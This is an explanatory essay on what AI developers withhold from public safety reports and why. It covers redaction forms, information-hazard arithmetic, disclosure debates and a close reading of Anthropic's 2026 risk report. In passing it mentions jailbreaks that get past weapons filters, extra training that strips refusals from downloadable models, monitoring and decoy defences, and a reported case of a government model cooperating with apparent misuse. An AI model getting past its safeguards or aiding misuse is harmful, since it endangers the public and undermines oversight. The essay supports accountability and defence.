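# Redaction and Withheld Detail in Public AI Safety Reports

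## What is left out of AI safety reports, and in what forms?

In AI safety reports, companies describe how much harm their AI models could do and what they have done to prevent it. The reports deal mostly with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies publish them partly by choice and partly because California law now requires it. The reports are never complete. A company may withhold a test question because the answer would help someone poison people, a training method because a rival would copy it, or a result because it is embarrassing. Readers often cannot tell what was withheld or why.

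### The documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at models whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.

Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on how they identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks. The frameworks vary in substance and in name ("preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy"). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to work out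 whether the company had kept them, so even a framework published without redactions can give readers little to check.

Frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it is near a threshold. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score the model.

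The results go into two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is published with a new model and describes the model's tests, results and safeguards. A risk report presents evidence and arguments about how much risk a developer's models pose, given the safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, was the first under the current version of the company's policy. It includes models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company plans to publish a new report every three to six months instead of one with each release.

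### From the black bar to silence

The most visible form of withholding is the marked redaction. Anthropic printed "[Appendix redacted]" in the contents list of its February report, between an appendix on protection levels and another on guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Readers can't see the appendix's title, but they know that it exists and where it stood. A careful redaction can leave much more. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, give a sample test question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the procedure, but disclose that the protocol has four steps and runs to about 600 words, and that the question is of middling difficulty for the test.

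A stated summary lets the reader know that a longer account exists and gives the gist of it. For catastrophic risk assessments, SB 53 requires only summaries from large developers. It is hard to judge how much a summary omits because it has no black bars, and even in a redacted document, bars mark only text that was once written into it. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI models, lists its evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). That evidence included five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, a draft internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. The bars in the published report don't represent the draft review or the answers.

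Rounding and aggregation are harder to notice. They replace many results with one figure or phrase, which hides the differences among them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out that a reader could not tell whether those questions required recalling facts or planning. The distinction matters a good deal if the concern is a model that can plan.

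Developers also publish findings without identifying the models or outside partners involved. In August 2026, Anthropic discussed an unreleased model, apparently more powerful than its best public one, under the label "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. Readers who don't know who ran a test can't ask the evaluators about it.

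Developers can withhold information temporarily by delaying publication. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the day it releases a new model, but a model used only internally has no release day to set that deadline. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which developers would state which audiences received results at each stage, so that readers could at least see the delay.

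Other omissions are not marked at all. Reed and colleagues found several when they compared three system cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six biology and chemistry tests with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three (for one test the experts had taken a harder version).

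Such a gap can be innocent, as OpenAI's card for its o3 model shows. The card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the easier format might hide an improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. From the card alone, a reader could not tell whether the omission was an oversight or a convenient choice.

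Sometimes the whole report is missing. Reed and colleagues chose their three companies from among the most open and mention others that had released no report for their flagship models. A company can also be missing from a joint report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR let any participant leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

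### Why the mark matters

A reader who sees a marked gap can identify which conclusion depends on the missing passage and trust that conclusion less, or ask someone who has seen the full version. An unmarked gap does more damage because it changes the meaning of the remaining text.

Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model that has it. A reader who sees one reassuring result, and takes it for the only test, has fairly good evidence that the ability is absent. Now suppose the developer ran five independent tests and published only a reassuring one. The chance that a dangerous model yields at least one such result is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so the published result is weak evidence, though nothing in it is false. Disclosing that four other results exist, even without revealing them, would stop the reader from relying on the published one. Researchers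 call this selective publication the file-drawer problem, and *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to explain how they deal with it.

Some documents mark only some of their redactions. Companies in METR's pilot could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a deletion only if it thought the deletion was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated once, at the top of the document, that except where noted, no redacted information was important to those conclusions. METR concedes that this was a subjective judgement and that it did not note some deletions of interesting supporting detail. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of how important the missing information is.

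Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of its risk reports, but this promise doesn't cover evidence that was never written into them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was moderately reassured by the August 2026 report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He could not have verified that assumption by reading the report, however closely.

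### Who reads what, and the reasons for withholding

Governments and external reviewers may see material that is left out of the public version. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to giving the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them. An external reviewer is an outside organisation that sees withheld material and publishes a judgement on it. METR (2025) did this for a pilot risk report on sabotage by AI models, for which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts.

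Employees of the same developer may also see different versions of a report. Anthropic has committed to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. For a formal external review, it will redact only what the law prohibits it from sharing or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, so an outside reviewer may read more than an ordinary employee does.

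Developers give six main reasons for holding something back:

- **Public safety.** The passage would help someone cause harm. Writers on the subject call this an information hazard.
- **Security of safeguards.** The passage would help someone get past the filters, monitoring or locks that protect the model.
- **Trade secrets.** The information is valuable because competitors lack it.
- **Legal prohibition.** Export controls, national security rules or a contract with a third party forbid disclosure.
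- **Privacy.** The passage identifies a person.
- **Unspoiled tests.** Once questions are public, later models may train on them, and a high score then measures memory.

Official lists of reasons for withholding detail partly overlap with this one. According to AGORA, SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and to comply with other laws. Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but says its list is not exhaustive. Neither list includes the concern that publishing test questions could spoil the test. Reed and colleagues accept that concern but think it justifies less withholding than developers suppose, since a single sample question would tell readers a lot and leave the rest of the test private.

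A passage may be withheld for several reasons at once. For example, a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, might defeat a filter for weapons questions. Publishing an account of it could help a would-be attacker, expose a weak point and show competitors how the filter works. If an outside firm found the flaw, a contract may also forbid disclosure. These reasons expire at different times. A repair may end the security concern within weeks, while the filter's design stays commercially valuable for years. Readers need to know which reasons apply to a passage to judge whether it could be published later, and general notices do not help much. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic explains that it removed text either because it would raise the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive, but readers cannot tell from that sentence alone which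 reason accounts for which gap.

### One paragraph in three versions

An invented example shows what information readers lose under each treatment. A developer has tested a model on practical virology. Words in italics give only the category of any hazardous or confidential detail that the full version would name.

> We asked the model 50 questions about faults in laboratory work with viruses. Before the test we decided that a score below 40%, the average of 12 doctoral virologists, would rule out expert-level help. With its refusals switched off, the model scored 36% over five runs. On the 10 questions about *a step in producing a dangerous virus* it scored 70%, against 45% for the virologists, mostly because its answers included *a way around a common failure*. *A named contractor* wrote the questions.

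The redacted version keeps the first three sentences and then continues:

> On the 10 questions about [redacted: public safety] it scored [redacted: public safety], against [redacted: public safety] for the virologists, [redacted: public safety]. [Redacted: contract] wrote the questions.

The summary replaces the whole paragraph:

> We tested the model on practical virology; the full results are confidential. It scored below human experts, and we conclude that it does not give expert-level help.

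| What a reader may want to check | Full version | Redacted version | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 50 questions, five runs | The same | Nothing |
| Whether the developer set the cut-off beforehand | Yes, at 40% | The same | Nothing |
| Model against experts overall | 36% against 40% | The same | Direction only |
| Whether any part of the test points the other way | Yes, 70% against 45% | A separate result exists, direction unknown | No hint |

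Readers of the redacted version can still see that the reassuring overall score does not show how the model did on the ten hidden questions. A score of 36% on 50 questions means 18 right answers on average, so the model could have got all ten right, or none. Readers can also dispute the stated reason for the redaction. Nobody could learn how to produce a virus from a score of 70%, but they might from the topic and the workaround. A narrower redaction would have hidden only the topic and the workaround and left both percentages in place.

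The summary gives no false figures, but it omits the one result that might have changed a reader's mind. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when a detail really is too dangerous to print, the developer should give it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators explain whether redactions affect their conclusions. Here it would be enough for someone who had read the full paragraph to state in one sentence that the missing scores cast doubt on the developer's conclusion. That would reveal nothing about the virus.

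## When does publishing a safety finding make harm more likely?

In the hypothetical virology test, publishing the workaround was more dangerous than publishing the 70% score because the workaround would help an attacker far more. Whether to withhold a passage on safety grounds depends mostly on how much it would help an attacker and what everyone else would lose without it.

### How true information does harm

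The term "information hazard" comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers risks of any size and leaves out the benefits of sharing the information, so calling a passage an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

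Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information is communicated. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in a safety report, a laboratory protocol or the exact wording of a jailbreak. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or the news that something is possible, which may be enough for someone with the right training to work out the details. A developer could create an idea hazard by announcing that its model had completed a step of an attack that most people thought the model couldn't do.

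A passage can create an attention hazard even when everything in it is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find an effective one, and a developer that publishes a ranking of the threats it fears most shortens that search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a historical example in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

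A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom's main case is a bad role model, but he also mentions a firm's processes, which a competitor may copy. The closest thing in a safety report is an account of how a red team (a group that attacks a model to test it) got dangerous answers from the model, including which tools the team used, how it split up the task, and when a human stepped in. A hostile group could follow the same routine for a different weapon.

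Hiding information can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices that something is hidden may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom notes that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Marked redactions carry this risk, though it is usually small. Readers who see a black bar in a chapter on biological weapons learn only that the developer knows something dangerous about them, which they would have guessed.

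Lewis and colleagues add that the hazard also depends on who might misuse the information. Only something like a state could use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Developers can share easily discovered facts widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know them already. But when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, even an easy fact may be risky to publicise, since many of them would never have found it.

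### An estimate of the added harm

A simple product captures most of this:

added harm = ill-intentioned readers × share who would learn the fact only from this report × rise in each one's chance of success × damage if an attack succeeds

Cybersecurity analysts break risk down in a similar way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FAIR, which separates how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be.

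Suppose a developer's model outscored virologists on laboratory troubleshooting. The developer is deciding whether to publish this headline result and whether to publish the detailed method, which is the workaround behind the score. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Factor | Headline result | Detailed method |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-intentioned readers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share who would learn it only from this report | 80% | 50% |
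| Rise in each one's chance of success | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if an attack succeeds | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Expected added deaths** | **0.08** | **100** |

The method does 1,250 times as much expected harm as the headline. The headline reaches eight times as many ill-intentioned people who did not already know it, but the method raises each reader's chance of success 10,000 times as much. News coverage makes the headline look more dangerous, but it mainly affects how many people a disclosure reaches, which matters less here than how much the disclosure helps each of them.

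Publication also helps people who want to prevent the attack. Suppose the headline has a 5% chance of leading the developer or a regulator to strengthen the safeguards, and that stronger safeguards would cut the probability of such an attack by 1 in 1,000. The headline would then save an expected 0.05 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 0.5 lives, which outweighs the 0.08 deaths. If publishing the method as well doubled the chance of stronger safeguards to 10%, it would save another 0.5 lives but cause 100 deaths. Publishing the method would have to help defenders 200 times as much for the lives saved to equal the deaths. The benefits and harms can be closer in biology. In the 2011–12 dispute over two bird flu papers, the details that might help an attacker could also help health agencies spot dangerous strains.

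The case for withholding the method is stronger than the case for publishing the headline, because it holds even if the guess in the table is 100 times too high. The case for publishing the headline fails if the headline raises each reader's chance of success by more than about 1 in 16 million. That is some six times the guess in the table, and nobody can measure such a small number that precisely. Lewis and colleagues regard this uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. They also say that information which clarifies the degree of hazard is very valuable. Test results in a safety report provide such information, so caution can also be a reason to publish.

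The damage factor cancels out of the comparison when both sides concern the same attack. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accordingly treat severity as amplifying the security effects of disclosure, good or bad. Lewis and colleagues are warier of extreme cases. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus let it kill vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs. But Lewis and colleagues think disclosure may need stronger reasons when the worst case threatens civilisation, which is sensible where the benefit is speculative and the damage irreversible.

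The product also has a technical weakness because it multiplies averages as if the factors were independent, a shortcut that Jackson and colleagues also find in some FAIR-style models. But people who can use a method often already know it. Suppose that only half of the 200 readers in the table could use the method at all, and that it would raise their chance of success by 2 in 10,000. The average increase across all 200 is still 1 in 10,000. Publication adds no deaths if those 100 capable readers already know the method, but it adds 200 if they don't.

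Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the dangerous middle group of people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this group depends on which part of a publication is considered. A scientific insight helps capable groups that just missed it, while ready-made code helps people who could never have written it. An estimate of the harm from publishing a safety report should therefore be the sum of separate estimates for each group of readers.

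The benefits of publishing detail need the same scrutiny, since detail helps oversight only if somebody uses it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers in a pilot and found that none cited a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded it, but the result suggests that developers should not assume publication alone will lead anyone to check their work.

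### Which parts of a report carry the hazard

A broadly worded capability threshold creates little risk, because a phrase such as "significant help with biological weapons" names a category that any serious attacker has already considered. The risk grows as the wording becomes more specific. A threshold that named a particular pathogen and the laboratory step at which a model would help most would be a serious attention hazard, because it would show attackers where to focus.

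An attacker can use published scores to choose a model. This helps little with a public model, because anyone can test it, and scores for an unreleased model matter mainly to people who might steal it. Scores broken down by task need more care than totals, because they can show where a model could replace an expert the attacker lacks.

Publishing sample sizes and numbers of runs is close to harmless. Overseers need them to judge a result, and an attacker learns nothing about viruses from knowing that a test had 50 questions. Tests of the safeguards themselves are an exception. If a developer reveals how many hours its red team needed to find a jailbreak, attackers can estimate how long it would take them, which may deter them if the figure is large or encourage them if it is small.

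Publishing the average score of 12 virologists as a human baseline reveals no virology. Publishing a baseline for each question is riskier because it shows which steps trained people get wrong. Lewis and colleagues consider the hardest parts of a dangerous project the most hazardous to disclose, because an attacker is least likely to work them out alone.

How much a test question reveals depends on its content. A question that requires recalling a textbook fact gives nothing away. A question about an obstacle in weapons work reveals that the obstacle exists and that specialists think it important. A full set of such questions might outline the project even without the answers, though a single sample would reveal much less.

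Expert protocols are the most hazardous material to publish. These are the step-by-step procedures and marking guides that specialists write so that graders can tell a working answer from one that only seems plausible. They are specific and checked by an expert, and they may also contain tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientific papers seldom convey. Lewis and colleagues describe the absence of this knowledge from the literature as a possible barrier to biological misuse, and a good marking guide could remove that barrier.

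Publishing a gap in a model's safeguards makes it easier to get help with weapons from the model, even if the publication itself teaches nothing about weapons. An exact jailbreak may work even for a reader with no skill. Unlike a weapons protocol, however, a jailbreak can stop working as soon as the developer repairs the filter. A general description, such as "role-play prompts sometimes got past the filter", helps attackers decide what to try, but it also helps other developers decide what to defend against. Whether publishing it does more good than harm depends on how quickly those developers can act on it.

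### How harmless pieces combine

Judging each part separately can miss the danger the parts pose together. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown.

Publishing a detail can add far more risk when the other details an attack requires are already public. Suppose an attack requires four pieces of knowledge, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of working out each one unaided. The chance of getting all four is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Publishing one piece raises it to 1 in 1,000, an increase of 0.09 percentage points. If the other three pieces are already public, publishing that same piece raises the chance from 10% to 100%, an increase of 90 points, which is a thousand times as large. Publishing a piece also adds more risk if it is harder to work out. If the attacker had only a 1% chance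 of finding a particular piece, publishing it would multiply the chance of success by 100 instead of 10.

The information an attacker needs may be spread across several documents. If the two percentages were restored to the redacted virology paragraph, readers would know that the model beats specialists at some step in producing a dangerous virus, but not which step. If the contractor that wrote the questions then named the step in a conference talk, an attacker could combine the two sources to learn which part of the project to hand to the model, though neither is much use alone. A developer therefore has to consider what others have published and are likely to publish, and to reassess over time, since a fact can become more hazardous when a necessary technique gets cheaper.

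Developers could argue the opposite from the same facts, saying that the passage adds little to what is public or that someone else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe encountered this argument in the debate over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica, partly to show that holding back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may discover things for themselves or learn them from each other, but they would leave other researchers' publications out of the calculation. A researcher should instead ask what the whole field should do. Otherwise, as in the puzzle, four developers could each publish one piece because it is nearly harmless alone, and together raise the attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to certainty.

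Without a limit, this argument could be abused to justify withholding everything, because almost any fact could help an attacker when combined with others. A developer that relies on it should at least be able to tell a reviewer with full access which other facts it has in mind and how easily an attacker could get them.

### The case against secrecy

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is much easier to change than a whole system whose design has leaked. When the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret, Schneier (2004) objected in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security.

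Two hypothetical weaknesses help show the limits of such arguments. One is a prompt that gets past the weapons filter of a model running on its developer's own computers, where the developer can repair the filter for every user at once. The other is that a short round of extra training removes the refusals of a model whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies.

Kerckhoffs's principle is useful for the fixable prompt. The developer should assume that attackers will find it, and should build further defences that still work when they do. Keeping the prompt secret makes sense for the short time a repair takes, and cybersecurity has settled customs about how long that should be. For the downloadable model, the principle would have been most useful before release, because a model that is safe only until someone discovers the extra training is not safe. After release, the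 developer cannot fix the copies people already have. The principle covers only how to design a system, so it does not require anyone to publish an attack.

The law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when cryptographers are right that disclosure helps security and when the military is right that "loose lips sink ships". His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The cryptographers' open-source view fits disclosures that mainly help defenders, and the military view fits those that mainly help attackers. Information that would help both a great deal is best shared selectively, and information that would help neither much may as well be public. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model is only semi-mathematical,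 because it ranks its factors high or low without attaching numbers.

The protection a defence gets from secrecy depends heavily on what attackers learn from each attempt. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a covered pit with a hidden camera. The pit works once, and then the survivors warn their friends. The camera can keep working because an intruder may never notice it.

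A filter on a hosted model is closer to the pit. Attackers can easily send it prompt after prompt and share whatever works, so the fixable weakness will not stay secret, and disclosing it after the repair helps other developers with similar filters. Monitoring that silently flags suspicious accounts is closer to the camera, and a developer has better reason to hide what triggers it. Attackers can experiment unobserved on their own copies of the downloadable model, so secrecy fails even sooner, but defenders have no repair to install. Disclosure therefore helps mainly attackers while few of them know the trick, and makes little difference once most do. Laboratory work on pathogens is harder to probe this way because every attempt takes materials, time and skill, so an expert protocol may stay secret much longer than a filter's weakness.

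In his draft, Swire also expects companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society, so a developer's own view of which disclosures would help attackers needs some outside check.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the lessons of disclosing software flaws carry over to AI. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and distribute the repair automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw even if nobody publishes it. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. No simple remedy was fully effective short of replacing the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In nuclear engineering, publication helps defenders even less, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

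Shevlane and Dafoe place much AI misuse closer to the case of locks, because it exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Detectors are an imperfect defense. When researchers filtered the output of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

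That conclusion does not apply equally to the two weaknesses. The prompt on the hosted model is like an ordinary software flaw, so the usual case for disclosure after a repair still holds. The downloadable model is like the locks, and detailed instructions for removing its refusals would help attackers more than defenders. A warning without those instructions can still be useful, because governments and other possible victims can prepare for misuse without knowing the training recipe. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider only the effects on security, but openness has other benefits, and for a safety report these include holding the developer to account. A headline result that poses little security risk may be worth publishing for that reason alone.

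A developer may also wrongly believe that a problem cannot be fixed. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because no treatment was known, a journal agreed to publish their papers without the genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on countermeasures. Withholding the sequence also made it harder to check whether the toxin was in fact untreatable. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

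## What have developers withheld, and what reasons did they give?

Outsiders can most easily check a developer's reasons for withholding information when the developer marks each omission and gives the reason beside it. Anthropic has promised to mark every redaction in its risk reports, so readers can count them. The reports also show how much a company can leave out without marking the omission.

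### Anthropic's stated reasons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, allows redaction on four grounds: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Intellectual property is the broadest. Besides trade secrets, it covers technical details of models, training methods and "other confidential business information", a phrase that could include almost any unpublished fact about a company's work. The main restraint is a general aim to minimise redactions.

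Anthropic promises to mark redactions, but it only aims to give a brief justification for each one, and it admits that many justifications will be "very high-level". The promise applies only to risk reports. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades itself, but in the policy's section on the roadmap, it doesn't promise to mark the redactions.

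Some goals on the roadmap produce documents that the public never sees. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that it had completed one such goal, an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Readers cannot judge the report's quality from the announcement.

The notices in individual reports give narrower reasons than the policy does. Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons in its pilot report on sabotage by AI models and repeated them with small changes in two later reports.

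| Document | Safety reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report, 2025 | The text would "directly increase" misuse risks | The text is commercially sensitive, and the public benefit doesn't justify revealing it |
| Anthropic, sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same | The same, with "proprietary" information added |
| Anthropic, risk report on Mythos Preview, 2026 | The text would increase misuse risk ("directly" is gone) | The same as for Opus 4.6 |
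| Anthropic, policy version 3.4, July 2026 | Someone could exploit the information to cause harm | The information is proprietary |

The safety reason now covers more information, because many harmless-looking facts could help an attacker in some way, but far fewer would directly increase the risk of misuse. Under the commercial reason in the three reports, Anthropic weighs the sensitivity of a passage against the benefit of publishing it. The policy's list of grounds doesn't include this test, although Anthropic asks external reviewers to consider the balance.

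These differences don't prove that Anthropic has started to redact more, because a policy covers everything a company might need to withhold, and a notice in a report covers only what it did withhold. But a reader has a better argument against a redaction under the older wording, because Anthropic would have to claim that the public benefit was too small.

### The marked gaps of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report of about 100 pages. The contents list and first 82 pages contain 16 marked omissions, counting a repeated footnote each time it appears. The remaining pages, mostly appendices, may contain more.

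| Stated ground | Gaps | Subject of the surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 5 | The model's reliability, the filtering of training data, use by other AI developers, and a government version of Claude (twice) |
| Public safety | 8 | Vetting of customers, exemptions from filters (twice), the bug bounty, threat intelligence, jailbreaks, stolen model weights, and one whole section on safeguards |
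| None beside the gap | 3 | A change to the safeguards, a way of misusing the model, and an appendix |

The explanations are general, in line with the warning in the policy. A typical footnote reads "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection", which only repeats a category from the policy. Readers can't tell how much Anthropic removed.

None of the 16 marks cites legal compliance or privacy. That is a little surprising in the passage on Claude Gov, a version of the model for classified government work, where a reader might have expected national security to be the reason. Anthropic found that Claude Gov cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often than usual, in some cases beyond what the company had intended. Anthropic considered this of little relevance to sabotage, then redacted some text to protect intellectual property. The missing text may well describe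 how Anthropic trained the model, which would fit that reason, but that is a guess.

All eight redactions labeled "public safety" are in the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, but the text around them is about filters, customers and jailbreaks. They seem to protect the safeguards more than any knowledge of biology. Using the same label for both kinds of information makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic could publish the redacted text once it has repaired a filter.

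Anthropic has long described its defences only in outline. According to its policy page, it published a list of planned security controls in October 2024 and kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers. The list still gave some specifics, such as the company's plan to catch intruders with decoys, including fake model weights. Disclosing this plan gives a thief reason to doubt whatever he steals without revealing where the decoys are.

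Two of the gaps without a stated reason could affect a reader's view of the risk. Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon from its models, and the seventh reads only "[redacted]". The company says the use of a publicly known jailbreak is more likely than any of the items listed after it, including the seventh. It explains why for most of those items, so readers can disagree with its reasoning, but they have to accept the claim about the seventh without an explanation.

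The other gap is in a list of changes to the safeguards since May 2025. The next item on the list is a cutback. Anthropic had "de-emphasized" monitoring conversations after the fact because it hadn't found the results useful enough. The missing item might be another cutback or a new protection. Even a note saying whether the change made the safeguards stronger or weaker would help readers, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

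The contents list omits the redacted section 4.5.2.8, skipping from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9, though the section's heading appears on page 71. Elsewhere, Anthropic refers readers to Appendix 7.12 for details of how it protects model weights, but the list of appendices ends at 7.9 and puts that subject at 7.8. The wrong number is most likely left over from an earlier draft. It could also mean that Anthropic removed several appendices without marking them, but it is weak evidence for that.

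There is also some evidence that where marks appear, they show every cut. The sabotage chapter is nearly identical to Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR appears to have reviewed a version of that report with five passages that are missing from the public one, and the chapter has five marks. Equal counts would be likely if Anthropic had marked every cut, but they don't prove that the marks stand for the same five passages.

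### Omissions without a mark

The chapter on automated research, which covers the danger that AI systems will speed up science, including AI research itself, faster than society can cope with, has no marked redactions but leaves out a good deal. Anthropic describes two in-house sets of tests in a few lines each. It says Opus 4.6 reached or came close to the top of the scale on most tasks in the first set, but gives no scores. On the second set the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic could have ruled out that it was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Readers would need to see some of the tasks to judge how much that result matters.

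Anthropic also uses charts of its models' rate of improvement to look for signs of acceleration. Its best estimate, which it reports with low confidence, is that exponential progress had been relatively steady for about a year. The chapter doesn't include the charts. They may contain commercial secrets, but Anthropic gives no reason for leaving them out. Its policy doesn't require one, because the charts were never in the report and so were not redacted from it.

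The public text of this chapter also lagged behind what a reviewer had seen. In May, METR (2026) published one review of the chapter as originally received and another that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public version. METR recommended that readers use the original review. Readers could not see the changes discussed in the second review until the new text appeared.

Developers can also omit names without marking the omission. Anthropic discloses that "a major life sciences company" can use up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters that block help with biological weapons, but it doesn't name the company or say that it has withheld the name. The policy mentions protecting the identity of organisations Anthropic works with, and naming a customer with so many exemptions might make its staff a target for anyone trying to steal access. Anthropic did publish the number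 of exemptions, which is more useful than the name for judging risk.

Elsewhere, Anthropic says openly that it is withholding material but gives no reason. It has released Petri, a tool that tests AI models for bad behaviour, but uses a broader internal version for its own assessments. It wrote that it would not release the internal materials and planned to share them privately with an outside evaluator. Readers learn more from this than from a blacked-out passage, because they know what the material is and who is meant to see it.

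A missing number can be harder to notice, as Anthropic's reporting on jailbreaks shows. The company had predicted that powerful, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In February it reported that it knew of no such jailbreak in the previous six months or more, which is better than predicted. It also admitted that jailbreaks found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, but didn't say how long. The admission is to its credit, but without the times, outsiders can't tell whether the delay was a few days or several months, or whether the next report shows an improvement.

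Counting redaction marks would be an even poorer way to compare companies. A count would leave out the unmarked gaps in the biology results for OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a company that published no report would get a perfect score. A fair comparison has to check each company's documents against a list of what a report should contain, as the STREAM comparison did for biology and chemistry tests.

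### Biology results without the biology

Developers have an obvious reason to withhold the content of tests on biological weapons. Anthropic's February report shows how much they can still publish, and what readers can't assess without that content.

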